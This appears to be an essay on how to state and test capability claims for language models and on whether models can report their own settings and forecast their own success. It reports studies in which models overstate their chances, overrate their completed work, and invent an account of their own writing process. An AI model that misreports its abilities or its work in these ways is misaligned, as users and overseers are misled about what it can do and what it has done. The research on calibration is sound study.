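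The number of answers isn't always a good measure of the budget. GPT-5.6 has a "pro mode" in which it does more work on a request before returning a single answer. OpenAI lets operators combine this mode with any of six effort levels, so a single answer from one GPT-5.6 model could come from any of 12 configurations. Much of the difference in cost would show up in the number of tokens billed.

### Whether a locked sampler is part of the model

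Harding and Sharadin count the sampler as a background condition, along with the tokenizer and the provider's hidden instructions. They suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model. Testers of GPT-2 vary its temperature but not its weights, so under this rule the weights are part of GPT-2 and the temperature isn't.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a harder case. Customers can't change its temperature, top-p or top-k, so these stay fixed in every evaluation that uses Anthropic's API. If those were the only evaluations, the rule would make the sampler part of the model. It would likewise make reasoning a setting of Opus 4.8, where customers can turn it off, but part of Opus 5.5, where they can't.

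This result is sensible for customers, because someone who can use Opus 4.7 only with Anthropic's sampler has little use for a claim about what its weights could do with another sampler.

But the rule refers to *all* evaluations, and Harding and Sharadin apply it strictly. They count the tokenizer as a background condition because a few researchers have varied it, even though nearly every test of a language model uses the model's own tokenizer. In one study, splitting the text differently significantly improved results on a set of abstract puzzles. By the same standard, a single internal test of Opus 4.7 at another temperature would exclude the sampler from the model. Customers would then have no way of knowing what "Opus 4.7" refers to.

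The rule can also make a model's identity depend on its provider's policies. If Anthropic unlocked the temperature and people began to vary it, the sampler would stop being part of Opus 4.7, even though the weights stayed the same. If Anthropic instead changed a locked default, it would have replaced the model. Developers could undo Anthropic's 2025 change to the default top-p, but they couldn't undo a change to a locked setting, and they might notice only that their success rates had changed.

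These problems mostly disappear if we distinguish the weights from the service, which includes the sampler and everything else the provider fixes. "All evaluations" can then mean all those available to the claim's intended audience. For example, Anthropic's engineers can treat the temperature as a setting, while its customers treat it as part of the service they buy. A claim about the service should name the provider and the date, because the provider can change the service without changing the weights.

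### Three claims about one model

A capability claim also has to make clear which settings it covers. Let *p*(*s*) be the success probability under settings *s*, which here include the prompt and the effort level, and let *t* be the success rate that counts as "can". Then "the model can do it" might mean any of the following:

- **Some setting:** *p*(*s*) ≥ *t* for at least one *s*.
- **The deployed setting:** *p*(*d*) ≥ *t*, where *d* is the setting that the operator actually uses.
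- **A stated range:** *p*(*s*) ≥ *t* for every *s* in the range.

Imagine a model that finds errors in invoices. The operator can choose between two prompts and three effort levels, with these success rates:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Detailed prompt | 20% | 50% | 95% |

The operator uses the short prompt at medium effort. The model's success rate is 95% under the best setting, 70% under the deployed one and 20% under the worst. If "can" requires a 60% success rate, the model can find the errors under at least one setting and under the deployed one, but not under every setting. If "can" requires 80%, the model can find them under at least one setting, but not under the deployed one.

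A company that buys the finished product needs to know how the model performs in the deployed setting. The 95% matters to the company only if it can persuade the operator to change the prompt and the effort level. For a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, a safety assessor needs to know how the model performs in the best setting, because an attacker will look for that setting.

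A claim about a range is useful to a developer whose customers all choose their own settings. If the model succeeds at least 80% of the time at every setting in the range, every customer who stays within the range can rely on that rate. An average gives individual customers less assurance. The six rates in the table average 60%, which would help the developer predict its customers' total number of errors if all six settings are equally common, but would badly mislead a customer whose success rate is 20%.

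### What "cannot" rules out

If "can" means success under some setting, "cannot" means failure under every setting. In the invoice example, a tester who tried only low effort would see success rates of 40% and 20%. If "can" requires 80%, she could truthfully report that the model can't do the task at low effort, but it would be wrong to leave out "at low effort".

Wang and colleagues leave out a similar condition in their work on whether training gives models new abilities. They define a task as impossible if its success probability is effectively zero "under the current model parameters", meaning the weights. Their notation for this probability includes the weights and the question, but not the prompt or the temperature. Yet they classify a task as impossible based on 128 failed attempts, each made with a particular prompt and sampling settings. The failures show that *p* is probably below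 2.3% under those settings. They don't show that it is that low under all others, and Orly and colleagues found questions that a model never solves at temperature 0 but sometimes solves at a higher one.

The training results don't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues count problems that a model can solve only after training as evidence of new abilities, but Harding and Sharadin would say that a model which needed very little training probably had the ability already. They don't specify how little is enough, but they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by how much computing the extra training needs. This would be more informative than a yes or no, since two models might both fail every test beforehand and need very different amounts of training to succeed.

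Searching for better settings soon takes a lot of computation. Five effort levels, three prompts and two sets of tools make 30 set-ups. A tester would need 29 straight failures with each, or 870 failed runs, to be 95% confident that none of them has a success rate of 10% or more. At 100 million tokens per run, the limit in AISI's simulated network attack, that could take 87 billion tokens. She could use fewer runs by trying every set-up a few times and then concentrating on those that get furthest, but she might abandon a set-up that would have succeeded later. Either way, a prompt that she never thought of might work.

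Locked settings leave testers with fewer options to search, but they also limit what the search can establish. Outside testers of Opus 4.7 can vary the prompt, the tools and the effort level, but not the sampler. If they search thoroughly and find no success, they have good evidence about what customers can do with the model, but weaker evidence about what someone who stole the weights could do, because a thief could use any sampler and train the model further.

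### A complete claim

A complete capability claim states the model version, the settings, the prompt, the budget, the number of trials, the tasks and the success rule. For the invoice model, it might read:

> In 70% of trials, version 2 of the model listed every error that two accountants had found in an invoice and no others. We ran it through its developer's API in November 2026 with the default sampling settings, medium effort, the short prompt printed below, no tools, and a limit of 20,000 output tokens per trial. We ran five trials on each of 200 invoices, drawn at random from one company's records for 2025.

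A capability claim should report the settings the provider applied, which may differ from those the tester requested. If the provider doesn't publish a locked value, the best description available is a dated one, such as "the default in November 2026."

The choice of tasks matters because some are easier to pass by luck. Wang and colleagues use a success rate of 12.5% to separate real capability from lucky guesses, but on a multiple-choice question with eight options, random guessing would also succeed 12.5% of the time.

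A success rule can also make a model's ability appear to change when it hasn't. Harding and Sharadin mention a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update, but only because it had begun to format its code differently and the rule counted the new format as a failure.

For a claim that the model *can't* do the task, the tester should give the same details for every set-up that she tried.

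## What a model can say about its own abilities

A chatbot asked whether it can check an invoice will often reply, "Yes, I can do that." But the model lacks most of the details needed for a complete capability claim. It has the prompt, a description of its tools and sometimes a count of its remaining tokens. Its input usually doesn't include the temperature, and it can't tell from a single run how many other runs the user will start. Anthropic's software sends the model an effort level, but the model would still need test results to know how often it succeeds at that level.

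A model can also easily write such a reply without any basis. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They argue that it was most likely imitating the way people describe their writing. A model that says "I can do that" might likewise be imitating a helpful person.

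### Reporting the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan then tried sampling temperature, which people don't have, so a model can't answer by imitating what people write about themselves. They ran Gemini 1.0 Pro at 0.5 and 1.5, on a scale that goes up to 2. When they asked for its temperature directly, the model usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high".

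They count these answers as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires only that a report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause it. Here the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer. They didn't measure how often the model was right, but they note that it was sometimes wrong.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, and the fever helped to cause her report, but she has only read a thermometer. On their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

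One study tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second experiment, each model also judged the temperature behind sentences that other models had written. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

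*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes this result as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but chance-level accuracy shows that neither the model itself nor the outside model could do so. The models' correct answers are therefore weak evidence of introspection, even in the lightweight sense.

A longer text would contain better evidence of the temperature. If it included 20 choices between two tokens whose logits differ by 1, the less likely token should appear about twice at temperature 0.5 and about seven times at 1.5. Anyone with the weights could recompute the probabilities and count how often the less likely token appears. The models in these experiments saw only a sentence and seem to have judged its style.

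Some philosophers and researchers think introspection requires more than accuracy or special access. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that a person who feels hungry can't wonder whose hunger it is, whereas a model that infers a high sampling temperature from a text could be wrong about which model wrote it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) hold in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model must also represent its own internal representations. A rule that prints a warning when some internal number gets too high would report an internal state without meeting this requirement.

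These disagreements matter less for capability claims than for debates about machine consciousness. If an operator wrote the temperature into the system prompt, the model could report it truthfully without introspection. A success rate is a fact about many runs, so the model has to predict it and can't read it from an internal state during one run.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models to predict their own behavior. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a programming problem would use at least one function from a list of common ones. It answered 92%, but only one of its five solutions did. Five is a small sample, but if the true rate were 92%, the chance of getting at most one such solution in five would be about 1 in 5,000.

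They also asked the models to predict whether changing the prompt would change their answers. A misleading sentence in an arithmetic problem moved GPT-5.5 from the right answer to a wrong one in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers wouldn't change.

Training on such questions improved the predictions of three families of open models, but it may not have given them any special access to themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports evidence of such access in leading models, although Comșa and Shanahan point out that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. An outsider with the same data may therefore predict a model's behaviour as well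 as the model does.

### Forecasting success

Research on models' forecasts of their own success goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and others studied whether language models know what they know. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the study found that larger models were well calibrated when judging their own answers, and that models could learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. A well-calibrated model succeeds, for example, on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success.

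Calibration differs from discrimination, which is a model's ability to give higher forecasts to the tasks it goes on to solve. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. A model that solves half its tasks and forecasts a 50% chance of success on every one is calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

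In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model was overconfident on average, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family. The researchers turned off reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before forecasting. Models that normally reason may therefore have forecast how well they would do with reasoning on, which could explain some of their overconfidence, but models that never reason were overconfident too.

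One attempt at a task can't show whether a model was right to forecast an 88% chance of success. *Blind Spots* compares models' forecasts with 32 attempts per task. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both forecast 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On average across a benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 percentage points too high and Qwen3.5-9B's were 38 points too high.

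Forecasts can be much less accurate for harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%. It settled nine of them, or 10%, with computer-checked proofs. That is an impressive mathematical result, but the forecasts would have been more accurate if the model had put 50% on every problem.

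Selecting problems by the model's own forecasts probably exaggerated its overconfidence. If a model's forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of the problems it rates above 50% will include many that it overrates. The researchers also didn't fix a budget for each problem, so the 10% success rate isn't the success probability of any one set-up. Even so, the forecasts were useful for choosing problems. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, but only five of the other 70.

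*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence helps to rank tasks but needs correcting before anyone reads it as a probability. If a tester finds that a model succeeds on 40% of the tasks where it states 90% confidence, she can read its next "90%" as 40%. This correction may fail when the tasks or settings change.

### Whether experience helps

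Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their own successes and failures. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, so a contract was worth accepting if the model's chance of success was above 50%. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and left the earlier contracts and results in its context.

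By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. All the models still forecast success rates above 50% after nine contracts. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts guided their decisions and that overconfidence cost them money.

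This kind of learning lasts only while the results are in the context. A new conversation starts without them unless someone supplies a record.

Getting further into a task doesn't necessarily improve a model's forecast of whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every step of longer software tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of the model watch each attempt and found the opposite trend. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, while its true success rate was 27%. But the forecasts fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded, so the drop didn't help identify runs that would fail.

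Models were still overconfident when Kaddour and colleagues had them review completed attempts. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated an average chance of success of 73%, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, when the true rate was 22%. A model's claim that it has completed a task therefore needs checking as much as its claim that it can. Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad work, so subtracting a fixed amount from each would have had much the same effect.

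### One forecast for two settings

Even a perfect forecaster would have trouble if it didn't know its settings. Suppose a model succeeds on a task 90% of the time at one setting and 40% at another, and its input doesn't reveal which one applies. If the two are equally likely, its credence, or degree of belief, that the next run will succeed should be

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The success probability is 90% in one set-up and 40% in the other, and 65% is the average of the two. That average gives the wrong answer when used to predict the results of more than one run. The chance of ten successes in a row is the average of 0.9¹⁰ and 0.4¹⁰, or 17%, because the model may be in the set-up where long streaks are common. If the success probability were 65% in both set-ups, the chance would be 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%.

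The results of earlier runs are also evidence about the setting. After one success, the better setting is 69% likely, and the credence that the next run will succeed rises to 75%. After one failure, the better setting is 14% likely, and that credence falls to 47%.

A tester who always uses the weaker setting would find the model's 65% forecasts 25 points too high, and one who always uses the stronger setting would find them 25 points too low. Either tester might blame the model's judgment when the model only lacked information the tester had about the setting. But not knowing the setting can't easily explain the results above, because it should make forecasts too low about as often as too high.

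### Choosing the words

The table shows several ways the model in this example could answer a user for whom a 60% success rate is enough.

| Answer | What it commits the speaker to | Whether it holds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| "I can do that" | The success rate in this set-up is high enough | Only at the stronger setting |
| "I might be able to do that" | Success is not ruled out | At both settings, and it would still hold if the rate were 1% |
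| "I usually succeed at that" | More than half of some group of runs succeed | For both settings together, but not for the weaker one alone |
| "I have a 65% chance" | A degree of belief about the next run | Until the model learns which setting applies |
| "90% at one setting, 40% at the other" | A success probability for each set-up | Whichever setting applies |

If "I can do that" means that the model's success rate is high enough, it has a 50% chance of being true. If it is only about the next run, it has a 65% chance under Mandelkern's Agentive Thesis. Neither chance is high enough to justify a flat assertion, and a customer may well take the sentence as a promise. But the model wouldn't need to know its settings if a 30% success rate were enough, because "I can do that" would then be true at both settings.

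"I might be able to" is safe but nearly useless, since it fits GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B equally well on the task that one usually solved and the other never did. "I usually succeed" requires a record of other runs, which a model normally doesn't have. A number is the most useful answer, provided that someone has measured the success rates for both one attempt and the best of several, and the user knows which one the number refers to.

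The operator will usually be the one to tell the model its success rate, and also knows which setting the product uses. If the invoice company's tests show that its chatbot finds every error in 70% of invoices, the company can put that figure in the system prompt, and the chatbot can repeat it truthfully.

It can also be unclear which model "I" refers to. Comșa and Shanahan note that a model can continue another model's conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. When an operator sends some of Claude Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8, one model may write "I can do that" and the other may have to do it.
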